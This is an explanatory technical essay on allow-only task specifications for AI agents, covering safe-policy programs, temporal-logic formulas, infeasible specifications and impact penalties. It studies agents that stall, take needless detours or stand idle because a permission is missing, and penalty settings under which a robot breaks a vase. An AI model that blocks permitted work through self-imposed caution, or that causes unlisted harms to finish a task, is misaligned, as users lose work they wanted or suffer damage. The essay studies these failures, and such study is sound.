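# Rigidity and Paralysis under Allow-Only Task Specifications

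## What is an allow-only specification, and why would anyone write one?

An allow-only specification sets a task for an AI agent by listing the effects the agent may have on the world and forbidding all others. Computer security has used the same default for decades, often under the name "deny by default", and so have programmers who check code against formal descriptions of it. If whoever writes the list forgets something, the agent refrains from an act it could have taken, which is usually harmless. But the agent may also stop halfway, refuse the task or do it in a roundabout way because the list lacks a permission that its writer would have given. This differs from over-refusal, where a trained assistant turns away acceptable requests because of a restriction it has learned, not one that someone wrote down for the task.

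*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) gives the example of a housekeeping robot whose user asks it to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The building also contains a carpet, three boxes and three doors, none of which the user has mentioned. The quickest route crosses the carpet and dirties it. On two slower routes, the robot goes through an open door, pushes a box out of the way and then opens a second door. On another, it goes around the boxes but still has to open that second door. The boxes might hold something fragile, and the robot, unlike the user, doesn't know what is in them.

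We can state the problem exactly with a few terms from planning theory. A *state* is a full description of the world at one moment, made up of the values of many *features*, such as where the robot is, whether the carpet is clean, and whether each door is open. A *policy* is a rule that fixes what the agent does in each state. A *reward* is a number attached to taking a given action in a given state, and the best policy collects the most reward over time. If the robot loses a point for every step, the best policy is the shortest route. An *effect* is any change the agent makes to a feature, whether or not the task required it, so the switch going off and the dirt on the carpet are both effects.

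Zhang and colleagues then sort the features by what the robot knows about its user's wishes. *Free* features are those it knows it may change, and *locked* features are those it knows it may not, such as a priceless vase that the user has warned it about. All other features are *unknown*, which here includes the carpet, the boxes and the doors. The allow-only rule treats unknown features as locked until the user gives permission. A *safe policy* is a way of acting that reaches the goal while changing only free features. If any exist, a linear program (a standard optimisation method) can find the best one. The robot's own location belongs among the free features, because the errand implies movement. If only the switch were listed as free, a literal reading would forbid the robot to leave its corner.

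### The two defaults, written out

The opposite default is the forbid-list, which names what the agent must not do and permits the rest. Linear temporal logic, a notation for how events may unfold over time that goes back to Amir Pnueli in 1977, shows how close the two are. Two of its operators are enough. As *SpecRLBench* (2026), a benchmark for learning agents that follow such formulas, defines them, F *p* ("eventually") requires *p* to be true at least once in the future, and G *p* ("always") requires *p* to be true at every step from now on. The sign ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". The allow-only version of the robot's task is:

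F (switch = off) ∧ G (*x* = *x*₀ for every feature *x* outside the free set)

Here *x*₀ is the value that *x* had at the start. The formula requires that the switch is eventually off and that every feature outside the free set always keeps its initial value. The "eventually" clause matters as much as the "always" clause, because a robot that never moves changes nothing and so satisfies the latter. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) therefore adds an explicit requirement that the robot reach the goal.

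The forbid-list version is:

F (switch = off) ∧ G ¬(*h*₁ ∨ *h*₂ ∨ … ∨ *hₙ*)

Each *h* is a harm that the author thought to list, so the formula means that the switch is eventually off and no listed harm ever occurs. Researchers often use this form. *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) has an agent cross a grid under the formula G(¬bomb) ∧ F(goal), which it calls "reach-while-safe". *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) checks robots doing household tasks against rules such as "always, no collision and no bad contact", written with □ and ◇ instead of G and F.

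If both lists ran over the same features, and the author had considered every one of them, either could be rewritten as the other by listing what it left out. They come apart over whatever the author did not consider. Suppose somebody puts a vase in the corridor after the author has finished. Under the allow-only formula the vase is a feature outside the free set, so the robot may not break it, and nobody had to edit anything. Under the forbid-list the robot may break it until somebody adds a line about vases. (This assumes that the robot's model of the world includes the vase. Zhang and colleagues give their agent a complete model, and what it lacks is only knowledge of the user's wishes. No list of features can protect an object that the agent does not represent at all.)

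The word "always" means that the allow-only formula must hold at every step. A robot that opens a closed door, walks through and shuts it again has still broken the formula, because the door was open for a few steps. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994), an early paper on keeping planning software from doing harm, distinguishes two kinds of constraint. "Dont-disturb" constraints hold throughout a plan and override the user's goal. "Restore" constraints only require the agent to put things back by the end, and the goal overrides them if it requires the change. The allow-only formula applies the stricter kind to every unlisted feature, which for doors and drawers is more than most users would ask for.

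### Lists of actions and lists of effects

Both formulas are about effects. Many of the lists people write for software agents instead name actions, such as the tools an agent may call or the commands it may run. Some name whole sequences of actions. *Sapien* (2026), a policy engine for AI agents, admits a tool call only if the calls so far, including the new one, form the beginning of an allowed sequence. The same call can therefore be allowed at one point in a task and rejected at another.

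An action list is comparatively easy to enforce, since a program between the agent and its tools can check each call against the list. But one action can have several effects. The robot may change its location but not the state of the carpet, and a list that permits walking across the carpet also permits dirtying it. In a software example from Weld and Etzioni, a user tells an agent to bring disk use below 90%, and the agent does so by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody had backed up. A plain list of commands can only permit deletion or forbid it, and both are wrong because deletion frees the space the user wants but can also destroy files the user would never agree to lose.

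Weld and Etzioni propose a constraint on effects: the agent must not bring about a state in which a file is gone and no copy of it is on tape. Before their planner adds an action to a plan, it checks each of the action's effects against each constraint. If an effect would violate a constraint, the planner looks for a way to keep the action and avoid the damage, in this case by archiving the file first. If it finds none, it drops the action and searches for another way to the goal. Their constraints form a forbid-list, but specifying effects also helps in an allow-only list, since its author can permit "less free space used" without permitting "data lost".

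In exchange, somebody has to state what every action does. Weld and Etzioni require each action description to list every change the action makes, and they assume that the agent is the only cause of change in its world. That is manageable for a toy planner but hard for a modern agent with a terminal, and an effect list ends up banning any action whose effects nobody can state. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, built a guard for language-model agents that denies any tool call unless it finds a satisfied permit. For one of their two test suites, they used reviewed contracts for 199 tools, each stating which resources a call reads or changes, and the guard required a separate grant for every effect. A general shell command can do almost anything, so the guard could not model its effects and blocked it outright. Tools of this kind accounted for 13% of the calls the guard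 stopped while the agents were under simulated attack.

### The case for refusing by default

The main argument for the allow-only default is that authors forget things, and forgetting a permission makes the robot less useful, while forgetting a prohibition makes it less safe. If an author leaves a door off an allow-only list, the robot cannot open it, so it takes a longer route or stands still, and the user loses some time. If an author leaves a vase off a forbid-list, the robot may break it.

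Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder applied this to computer security in 1975, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Their principle of "fail-safe defaults", which they credit to E. Glaser in 1965, is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion" (reproduced for a computer security course in Levchenko, 2017, *Principles*). One reason they give is that the designers of a large system will consider some objects inadequately, so lack of permission is the safer default. Another is that mistakes are easier to detect. A mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to cause a refusal, which somebody soon notices, while a mistake in a mechanism that excludes tends to allow access that should have been refused, which may go unnoticed for a long time in normal use.

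Recent experience with coding agents supports them. In 2026, at least two thirds of the command forbid-lists that developers had published for such agents turned out to allow operations that people expected them to block.

One reasonable defence of forbid-lists is that an author can write them in general terms. Huang and colleagues attach properties such as "fragile" or "microwavable" to 262 kinds of object and fixture and write their semantic rules over those properties, so the existing rules cover a new object once it has the right labels. This makes the list much shorter than it would be if it named each breakable thing in a kitchen. But an author can still forget a label, and an unlabelled vase is as unprotected as an unlisted one. Where the harms are few and known in advance, as in a grid with bombs, a forbid-list is enough, and it leaves the agent more freedom than an allow-only specification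 would.

Allow-only specifications can also be shorter. Programmers often specify a procedure by what must be true before it runs and what must be true after. Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter's *And nothing else* gives examples in which such specifications become long, cumbersome and hard to change, because the notation cannot express that the procedure changes nothing else. Someone specifying "turn off the switch" would have to add that the carpet stays clean, that the first box stays put, and so on for everything else in the building. Philosophers and AI researchers call the general difficulty the frame problem. Current tools let programmers state that nothing else may change. In OpenJML, which checks Java programs against written specifications, an "assignable" clause lists the memory locations that a method may write to. The method may not write to any other location, even if the write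 would leave the value there unchanged.

The argument for refusing by default assumes that refusal leaves the world in an acceptable state. Massacci, in *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle*, points out that Saltzer and Schroeder were thinking about the use of information. Someone whose request for a file fails is no worse off than before. But software that controls physical things can leave people worse off when it stops working or refuses a command. In the Finnish city of Lappeenranta, an attack on a building's internet connection made the heating controllers restart endlessly, and residents went without heat until people disconnected the system by hand. A graver case is the Ethiopian Airlines crash of March 2019, in which the pilots tried and failed to regain control from anti-stall software that faulty sensors had misled. The robot with the switch can safely stand still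 in a corridor if the switch runs a lamp, but if it runs an overheating pump, standing still is itself harmful and the allow-only default is much less appealing.

### Four costs

Even where refusal is safe, an allow-only list has costs, and it helps to keep four of them apart.

The agent may have no permitted route to its goal. In the 2020 version of the switch problem, every path to the switch changes something the robot has no permission to change. The specification is then *infeasible*, meaning that no safe policy exists in that building, even though the specification's wording contains no contradiction.

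Even when the robot has a permitted route, it may be a poor one. Zhang and colleagues note that the best policy which leaves unlisted features alone can seem needlessly slow or expensive to the user. The user is also less likely to detect this problem than a robot standing still in a hallway. A robot that takes a long detour does eventually turn off the switch, so the user may never learn that permission to open one door would have saved most of the trip.

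Whoever writes an allow-only specification also has to maintain it. Users often lack the time, patience or foresight to say which features an agent may change, as Zhang and colleagues observe, and they may wrongly assume that the agent has common sense about cats and vases. Someone also has to decide what else to allow when a robot moves to a building with new doors or an agent gains a new tool.

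These problems push authors to widen the list. After the third blocked errand, an author may well permit "doors" when the task needed one door, or "anything in the east wing" when it needed a corridor. This conflicts with Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, that every program should run with the smallest set of permissions its job requires, but the author has to put up with the interruptions. A missing route, a detour and an hour spent on the list are inconveniences for the user, whereas careless widening reduces safety, because permitting every door includes any door that must stay shut to keep the cat inside.

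## When does a list leave the agent with no way to do its task?

An allow-only list leaves an agent stuck when every route to the goal changes at least one feature that the list doesn't allow it to change. Whether this happens depends on the building as much as on the list, so the list's author can't rule it out by checking the list alone. Zhang and colleagues turn the question into a linear program, which a computer can solve for one map and one list at a time.

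### The program behind a safe policy

The program searches over visit counts, not routes. For each state *s* and action *a*, *x*(*s*, *a*) is the number of times the robot can expect to take that action in that state, with later visits counting for less. A visit after *t* steps counts γᵗ, where γ, the discount factor, is a number such as 0.9. In the 2020 version by Zhang and colleagues, the program maximises the total reward, Σ *x*(*s*, *a*) *r*(*s*, *a*), under these constraints:

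- Flow: for every state *s*′, Σ *x*(*s*′, *a*′) = [1 if *s*′ is the starting state, otherwise 0] + γ Σ *x*(*s*, *a*) *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*)
- Goal: Σ *x*(*s*, *a*) ≥ δ, summed over the states in which the task is done
- No change: *x*(*s*, *a*) = 0 for every state *s* in which a locked or unknown feature differs from its starting value

*T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to *s*′. The flow constraint means that the robot can be in a state only as often as it starts there or arrives from another state. Without it, the best solution would have the robot visit the switch an enormous number of times without ever travelling there. The no-change constraint is the allow-only rule, and it forbids visits to any state in which the clean carpet has become dirty. It applies to both locked and unknown features, so the program treats a door that the user has forbidden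 the same as one that the user forgot to mention.

A solution gives a policy directly. In each state it visits, the robot takes each action with probability equal to that action's share of the visits to that state. Zhang and colleagues call this policy *safely-optimal*, meaning the best of the safe policies.

Requiring zero visits to unsafe states is strict when actions have uncertain results. A robot whose wheels slip one time in a thousand could never drive past a box, because a slip might move the box. Zhang and colleagues note that one could instead cap the expected number of visits to unsafe states. This would reopen some routes, but it would no longer guarantee that the robot never enters an unsafe state.

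The 2018 program had no goal constraint, so a robot that never moves satisfies it. If the list closes every route and only the switch earns a reward, that program still returns an answer, a policy worth nothing, and standing still is as good as anything else. Zhang and colleagues call this a "trivially safe policy". With the goal constraint, the solver reports that no solution exists, and somebody can act on that. (The 2018 experiments avoided the problem by keeping carpets out of the left column and the top row of the grid, so that one safe path to the switch always remained.)

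*Automatic Synthesis of Switching Controllers for Linear Hybrid Automata* (2011) closes a similar loophole in control theory. In the paper, a controller succeeds if every possible run under its control stays within a safe set of states. A controller that blocked the system completely would pass this test because it would leave no runs at all, so the paper also requires every strategy to leave at least one run.

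Even standing still satisfies the specification only if the list allows the changes that happen anyway. Zhang and colleagues count the current time and the robot's power level among the features of the world. If the list allows the robot's location and the switch to change but omits the battery, a robot that stays in its corner breaks the specification as its charge runs down, and no policy can satisfy the no-change constraint.

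A side effect of the goal constraint is that δ works as a deadline, because later visits to the goal count for less. The 2020 experiments used γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1. If the run ends as soon as the switch is off, a visit to the goal after *t* steps counts 0.9ᵗ, which is below 0.1 once *t* exceeds 21. The shortest path across the six-by-six grid takes ten steps, well within that limit. In a larger building, the same settings would make the program report that no route exists when every safe route takes more than 21 steps.

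### A good route, a detour or nothing

In the 2018 building, four unknown features affect the robot's choice of route: the carpet, the second door and two of the three boxes. An author can free or omit each one, so there are sixteen possible lists. Working through the routes on the map gives these outcomes.

| What the list frees, besides the robot's location and the switch | Number of lists | Best safe route |
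|---|---|---|
| The carpet, with or without anything else | 8 | Straight across the carpet |
| The second door and at least one of the two boxes, but not the carpet | 3 | Push a box aside, then open the door |
| The second door only | 1 | Walk around all the boxes, then open the door |
| Neither the carpet nor the second door | 4 | None |

The number of permissions on a list is a poor guide to whether the agent can do its task. Allowing changes to both boxes is no better than allowing changes to neither, because the door behind them stays shut. Allowing changes to the carpet alone gives the quickest route. An author may therefore keep adding harmless-looking items without making the task possible.

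When a robot has no permitted route, a narrower permission can sometimes give it one. Zhang and colleagues suggest in the 2018 paper that a user might declare a door "revertible", so that the robot may open it if it is closed again by the end. A user who worries about the cat might accept this but refuse to have the door left open, and closing the door adds only one step for the robot.

### A sound formula in the wrong building

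A robot could easily satisfy the allow-only formula for this task in a building with a clear corridor to the switch. This building's layout makes the formula impossible to satisfy.

*Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) describes the standard way to check such a combination. A program first translates the formula into a Büchi automaton, a machine that reads a sequence of states and accepts exactly those that satisfy the formula. Two automaton states are enough for the allow-only formula, one for "the switch has not been off yet" and one for "the switch has been off". The automaton has no transition for a step that changes an unlisted feature, so it rejects a sequence as soon as such a step occurs.

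The program then combines the automaton with a map of what the robot can do. Each state in the combined graph pairs a state of the building with a state of the automaton, and a step exists only if both allow it. The program searches this graph for a "lasso", a path that leads into an endlessly repeatable loop through an accepting state. Here, the robot would walk to the switch, press it, and then stay put forever. If the graph has no lasso, no strategy can satisfy the formula in that building.

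Tumova and colleagues also warn that a failed search doesn't always mean the specification is at fault. The model of the world may be too cautious, or the search method may miss solutions that exist. In their example of an underwater vehicle, overestimating the current may make every plan look infeasible, and underestimating it may be catastrophic. The switch robot could have the same problem if it is modeled as dirtying the carpet on every crossing, even when its wheels are clean. The user would then be asked for a permission the robot doesn't need.

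### Which missing permissions are to blame?

When a specification is infeasible, Zhang and colleagues identify the omissions responsible using a concept from John Chinneck's work on linear programs that have no solution. An *irreducible infeasible set* is a set of unknown features that, when all are locked, leave no safe policy even if every other unknown feature is free. Freeing any one feature in the set as well makes a safe policy possible.

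Their 2020 paper gives a small example. A robot can reach a switch by an upper path, which changes features 1 and 2, or a lower path, which changes features 1 and 3. This example has two irreducible infeasible sets. One contains only feature 1, because both paths change it. The other contains features 2 and 3, because locking both closes both paths and freeing either reopens one. Locking features 1 and 2 also closes both paths, but that set isn't irreducible, because both paths stay closed when feature 2 is freed. The robot has a safe policy exactly when each irreducible set contains at least one feature the robot knows to be free.

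Now suppose that the user would accept a change to feature 1 with probability 0.5, and to each of features 2 and 3 with probability 0.6, independently of one another. For an acceptable route to exist, feature 1 must be acceptable and features 2 and 3 must not both be unacceptable:

0.5 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.5 × 0.84 = 0.42

If an agent can't ask the user and its list mentions none of the three features, it treats them all as locked and fails every time. In 58% of cases it is right to fail, because the user would have rejected both paths. In the other 42%, the list has blocked a path the user would have accepted.

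A forbid-list that omits the same three features produces the opposite error. The agent takes one of the paths, and the user accepts both changes on it with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. In the other 70% of cases the agent changes something the user minds, although in 12% of all cases the other path would have been fine. The allow-only agent never does damage here, but it never succeeds either. Zhang and colleagues chose the probabilities to compare ways of asking questions, so the 42% figure does not estimate how often real lists fail.

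The calculation does show where an author's effort helps most. If the author learns enough about feature 1 to raise its probability from 0.5 to 0.9, the chance that an acceptable route exists rises from 0.42 to about 0.76. Raising feature 2 from 0.6 to 0.9 increases that chance only to 0.48. An author with time to check only one feature should check one that forms an irreducible set by itself, because it is a bottleneck.

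The paper's shortcut for finding these sets is incomplete. It keeps every set that shares exactly one feature with each path, which works for the two paths above. But suppose there are three paths, which change features 1 and 2, features 2 and 3, and features 1 and 3. Locking features 1 and 2 closes all three paths, and freeing either one reopens a path, so the pair fits the definition. The shortcut misses it because the pair shares two features with the first path. No set passes the shortcut's test here, so an algorithm that relied on it would wrongly conclude that nothing blocked the robot. The correct method is to look for sets that share at least one feature with every path and would miss a path if any feature were removed.

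The engineers Chinneck describes want to drop as few constraints as possible to make their problem solvable. A robot can't drop constraints without the user's permission, because the user may care about any of them. If the robot can't ask for permission, Zhang and colleagues have it stop and tell the user that it can't reach the goal safely.

### Getting stuck halfway

The switch robot plans the whole errand before it moves, so if the errand is impossible, it finds out before leaving its corner. An agent that chooses one action at a time, with a guard checking each, may find out much later. It might push the box aside, discover that it isn't allowed to open the door, and leave the user with a moved box and a switch that is still on.

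*The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1989) surveys a theory of factory and network control from the 1980s that addresses this question. In the theory, a system produces a sequence of events, and a *supervisor* can disable some events but not others, such as a machine breaking down or a network losing a packet. The designer marks certain states as completed tasks. The supervised system is *nonblocking* if every sequence of events that can occur can continue to a completed task. If it blocks, some sequence of permitted events leads to a state from which the system can't complete any task.

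A rule that checks whole sequences of tool calls, like the one in the policy engine Sapien, always leaves the agent a permitted way to continue. This only partly protects the agent's ability to do its task, because the permitted calls may still fail or may not accomplish the task.

Ramadge and Wonham also show that two supervisors that are each nonblocking can block when they run together. Under joint supervision, an event can occur only if both supervisors enable it. Suppose the cleaning department gives the switch robot a list that allows the second door but not the carpet, while the security department's list allows the carpet but not the door. The robot can reach the switch under either list alone, but it has no route if it must obey both. Someone therefore has to test the lists together. Ramadge and Wonham call two sets of permitted sequences *nonconflicting* if every beginning they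 share can be continued to a complete sequence they also share.

Their theory also addresses excessive caution. Any set of acceptable sequences has a unique largest subset that a supervisor can enforce despite the events it can't disable. They call this the "minimally restrictive" solution, and for systems with finitely many states, a computer can find it in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the number of states. In their example, a cat and a mouse live in a maze of five rooms, and a supervisor can shut every door but one. The animals must never be in the same room and must always be able to return to their starting rooms. Shutting both in permanently would meet these conditions, but the minimally restrictive supervisor lets either one out while the other stays shut in. The mouse can visit three rooms when it is out.

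A minimally restrictive supervisor avoids the restrictions that an overcautious controller would add, but it still permits only sequences that the designer called acceptable. If the designer forgot to include the second door in an allow-only list, the supervisor forbids it too, and the largest enforceable set may be empty.

### When the surroundings can interfere

Zhang and colleagues assume that nothing in the building changes unless the robot changes it. Reactive synthesis, a field that constructs controllers from temporal-logic formulas, drops this assumption and requires the controller to succeed whatever its surroundings do. (Schmuck (2019) worked out a formal relation between reactive synthesis and supervisory control, which lets each field use the other's algorithms.)

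Raman and Kress-Gazit (2014), in *Unsynthesizable Cores*, distinguish two kinds of failure. A specification is *unsatisfiable* if the robot can't succeed whatever happens around it, for example because it must patrol rooms that no passage connects. It is *unrealizable* if the surroundings could prevent success, for example because somebody might close a door between the rooms. They treat the limits on the robot's movement as part of the specification, so by their definition the blocked switch errand is unsatisfiable, even though the allow-only formula alone is satisfiable.

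In an example from Raman and Kress-Gazit, a robot starts at the left end of a hallway and must reach a goal at the right end. It must keep its camera on, and it may not enter one region while it senses a person. If a person is always there, the robot can wander among the four rooms on the left forever without breaking a rule or reaching the goal. Raman and Kress-Gazit call this *livelock*. In *deadlock*, the robot has no permitted move at all. An agent under an allow-only list usually ends up in livelock, since it is normally still permitted to wait or repeat a harmless action. Livelock is hard to detect from outside because a robot that keeps moving between rooms looks busy.

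A specification is unrealizable if no strategy can guarantee success in the worst case. A synthesis program would reject the hallway task even if people leave the region every few minutes, because someone might never leave. The program may therefore report no solution for a specification that would work on almost any day.

### Explaining, repairing or breaking the specification

When a program finds a specification infeasible, its user needs to know why. *A Geometric Decision Procedure for STL Feasibility and Repair* (2026) argues that verification tools and language-model agents need feedback that shows how to correct the task, as well as a failure signal. Raman and Kress-Gazit explain failures with a *minimal unsynthesizable core*, a set of the robot's requirements that is impossible to meet but becomes possible if any one is removed. It plays much the same role as an irreducible infeasible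 set. In the hallway example, earlier tools would have highlighted all the safety rules as possible causes, but a minimal core leaves out the camera rule, which has nothing to do with the failure.

A specification may have several cores, and it cannot be met until the designer has resolved all of them. *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (2019) gives the example of an arbiter, a program that grants requests for access, whose specification has two minimal cores with one formula in common.

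Tumova and colleagues list several remedies from the literature, some of which suit allow-only lists much better than others. One is to revise the specification. *Automated Repair of Unrealisable LTL Specifications Guided by Model Counting* (2021) presents a genetic algorithm that makes small changes to the formulas to find workable versions close to the original. But a small change to a formula can have a large effect in the building. Changing one door from "unknown" to "free" is a single edit, and it may let the cat out. Such a tool can usefully propose edits to an allow-only list, but it has no basis for adopting them.

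Another remedy is to add an assumption about the surroundings. The same paper repairs a specification for a shared resource by assuming that the resource becomes accessible again and again. In the hallway, the designer could assume that the person keeps leaving. This has the advantage of leaving the permissions unchanged, but the guarantee now holds only where the assumption does, so the robot remains stuck if the person stays.

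The designer can also change what the robot is able to do. *Physically-Feasible Repair of Reactive, Linear Temporal Logic-based, High-Level Tasks* (2022) repairs impossible tasks by modifying the robot's skills. In one example, a table-setting robot carries drinks over electronics, and the repair changes the intermediate positions of the movement. This approach fits an allow-only list best because the robot finds another way to act within the user's existing permissions. A switch robot with wheels that leave no dirt could cross the carpet without anyone editing the list. But some tasks can't be done without the forbidden effect, such as getting through a closed door that must stay closed, and new skills don't help with those.

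The remaining option is to break some of the rules on purpose. Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues (2013) point out in *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* that earlier planners either satisfied the whole specification or reported failure. A car behind a parked vehicle should instead leave its lane briefly, because staying in lane matters less than arriving, and both matter less than avoiding a collision.

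Tůmová and colleagues' planner assigns a reward to each formula and looks for the behaviour that earns the largest total reward by satisfying formulas. If the rewards double at each rank, for example 1, 2 and 4, each formula outweighs all the lower ones together, so the planner never violates a formula just to satisfy lower-ranked ones. Trying every subset of *n* formulas could take 2ⁿ searches, about a million for twenty formulas. The planner needs only one modified search because it encodes the rewards in a single automaton.

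In that scheme a formula is either satisfied or not, so briefly crossing the lane marking counts the same as driving on the wrong side all day. *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (2013) instead defines a "level of unsafety" for each trajectory and compares trajectories in order of the rules' priority. Planners for cars still use this approach. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) ranks every rule in a single order and gives the example of a broken-down vehicle that a car can't pass without leaving its lane. The general reason for such planners, according to *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023), is that no system can guarantee that it will satisfy all its rules under all conditions.

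Minimum-violation planning works for traffic because people know the traffic rules and can rank them. An allow-only list mainly protects things its author never thought about, such as a vase they didn't know was there, and the author can't rank these individually. The author could rank the goal above all unlisted features, but then the robot will change any that keep it from reaching the switch. If the goal ranks below them, the robot stands still, as before. Any compromise would need a penalty for unlisted changes that the goal could outweigh, so the list would no longer prohibit those changes.

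## What changes if unlisted effects are penalised and not forbidden?

If unlisted effects are penalised but not forbidden, a missing permission no longer makes a task impossible. The robot may open a door its user forgot to mention if turning off the switch is worth more than the penalty. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, proposed whitelisting in *Worrying about the Vase*. This scheme permits a few effects and penalises the rest. It is an *impact measure*, a way of scoring how much an agent changes the world so that the change can be penalised. Turner thought whitelisting had an advantage over the hard rule of Zhang and colleagues because his agent can act even when no perfect outcome is available. But the agent may still do nothing, or it may break a vase because completing the task is worth more than the penalty.

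### How the agent scores a change

The agent begins by dividing what it observes into objects. For each object it keeps a probability for every class the object might belong to, for example 0.9 that something is a vase and 0.1 that it is a heap of shards. After each step it updates these probabilities and works out how much has moved from one class to another. If the robot bumps into the vase and the figures become 0.2 and 0.8, then 0.7 has moved from "vase" to "shards". A transition on the list costs nothing. Any other transition costs an amount proportional to the probability that moved, and the agent subtracts this from its ordinary reward:

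R̄(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = R(*s*, *a*, *s*′) − Penalty_W(*s*, *s*′)

Here W is the list, *a* is the action, and *s* and *s*′ are the states before and after it.

Each entry on the list has a direction. An author can permit "shards to vase", so that the robot may mend things, without permitting "vase to shards". A penalty on the total amount of change can't make this distinction, so saving a vase is penalised as much as breaking one. The agent can collect entries from recordings of acceptable changes, so the author doesn't have to write them by hand. But the penalty for unlisted changes depends only on what kind of thing an object is. A robot that wipes a hard drive with a magnet gets no penalty, because the drive is still a drive.

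Turner regarded classes as a rough approximation and sketched a finer version. In this version each object is a point in a *latent space*, a learned map on which similar things lie close together. The list stores the start and end points of every change in the recordings, and a new change from *z*₁ to *z*₂ costs its distance from the nearest recorded one:

Dissimilarity(*z*₁, *z*₂) = min [ *d*(*z*₁, *z*_start) + *d*(*z*₂, *z*_end) ]

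The minimum is over all recorded changes, and *d* is straight-line distance. If the recordings show someone opening a white door, the agent gets a small penalty for opening a similar grey door and a larger one for opening a safe. The penalty for an effect missing from the list is therefore often small, which should make the agent less rigid.

The formula can penalise a small change more than a large one. Suppose the only recorded change takes a door from 0 (shut) to 4 (wide open). Opening the door fully incurs no penalty, but nudging it from 0 to 0.1 incurs a penalty of 3.9, because that is the distance from 0.1 to the recorded end point. Unless the recordings also include the intermediate positions, the robot will incur a heavy penalty for every step of a movement that the author meant to permit.

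An effect's closeness to a recorded one can also be a poor guide to whether it is acceptable. An agent that learns from one repainted tile that other colours are fine might also learn, from a light that turned green, that it may turn green lights red. A commenter asked how an agent could learn the first without the second. Turner had no answer and accepted that unrecorded tile colours would still be penalised to some extent.

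Turner tested the class-based version in 100 randomly generated grid worlds of at most five squares by five. The agents earned reward for reaching a goal square quickly and lost none for breaking objects on the way. To imitate imperfect sensors, he drew the agent's confidence in each object's true class from a normal distribution with mean 0.8, and raised the standard deviation in steps from 0 to 0.175. An ordinary learning agent finished every world but broke more than 80 objects. The whitelisting agent broke almost none. It finished every world when the noise was low, but failed more often as the noise rose, in up to 10 of the 100 worlds.

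Those failures are a drawback of using the list, and sensor noise is a plausible cause. If noise makes a vase seem to turn into something else, the agent is penalised for a change that never happened. The worlds were tiny, though, and the simulation supplied the object classes, so the test shows that the method can work but not how often it would fail in a real building.

### Why no single penalty suits every task

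Suppose the robot gains 1 for turning off the switch, loses 0.2 for the time the trip takes, and loses 0.5 for each unlisted effect. Staying put scores 0. A route with one unlisted effect scores 1 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.3, so the robot goes. A route with two scores −0.2, so the robot stays put. It gives no sign that a permission is missing, because staying put is the best policy it can find.

If λ is the penalty for each unlisted effect and the route has *n* of them, the robot acts only when λ is below 0.8/*n*. Suppose one errand requires the robot to open a door and push an empty box, both harmless, and another requires it to break a vase. The robot does the harmless errand only if λ is below 0.4, and leaves the vase alone only if λ is at least 0.8. No value of λ achieves both, because the penalty depends on how many effects there are and not on how bad they are.

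The robot also accepts more unlisted effects when the reward is larger. If somebody decides that the switch is urgent and raises its reward to 10, the robot will accept up to nineteen unlisted effects at a penalty of 0.5 each. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) rejects penalties because, where rewards have no upper limit, some reward may be high enough to make a violation worthwhile. Its agent first narrows its choice to the actions that do best on violations, then compares their rewards. If unlisted effects are treated as violations, the robot again stands still when every route causes one.

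Designers often look for a workable λ by starting high and lowering it until the agent does something useful. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, warn that the agent can then go straight from inaction to unsafe behaviour. For example, suppose the switch robot can take a short route, with a time penalty of 0.2, that opens an unlisted door and breaks a vase, or a long route, with a time penalty of 0.55, that only opens the door.

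| Penalty per effect | Short route (two effects) | Long route (one effect) | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.20 | −0.05 | Stays put |
| 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.05 | Takes the long route |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 | Breaks the vase |

The robot takes the long route only when λ lies between 0.35 and 0.45. A designer who starts at 1 and lowers λ by 0.25 at a time skips this range, going from a robot that does nothing at 0.5 to one that breaks the vase at 0.25.

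Sometimes no value of λ works well. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. It will prefer a reaction that produces a little toxic waste to one that releases a lot of harmless oxygen. If λ is high, the plant shuts down, and if it is lower, the plant may poison people. The designer would have to specify which kinds of waste matter, which a general penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

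Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, let the penalty change while the agent works. They use no list of effects. Several weaker models score each proposed action and also a designated safe action *a*₀, such as deferring to a person. The penalty Δ(*a*) adds up how far each model's score for the action differs from its score for the safe one. If *U*(*a*) is the action's value to the agent, then in any given situation the agent always takes the safe action once λ reaches

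λ* = the largest value of [*U*(*a*) − *U*(*a*₀)] / Δ(*a*) over the other available actions

or zero, if that largest value is negative. With one unlisted effect and a net gain of 0.8, this gives the switch robot's threshold of 0.8.

To stay below that threshold without allowing too much harm, the controller raises λ after a violation and lowers it after a harmless step. The designer picks a tolerated violation rate, α, and a step size, η. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, a full violation raises λ by 0.095 and a harmless step lowers it by 0.005, so nineteen harmless steps cancel one violation.

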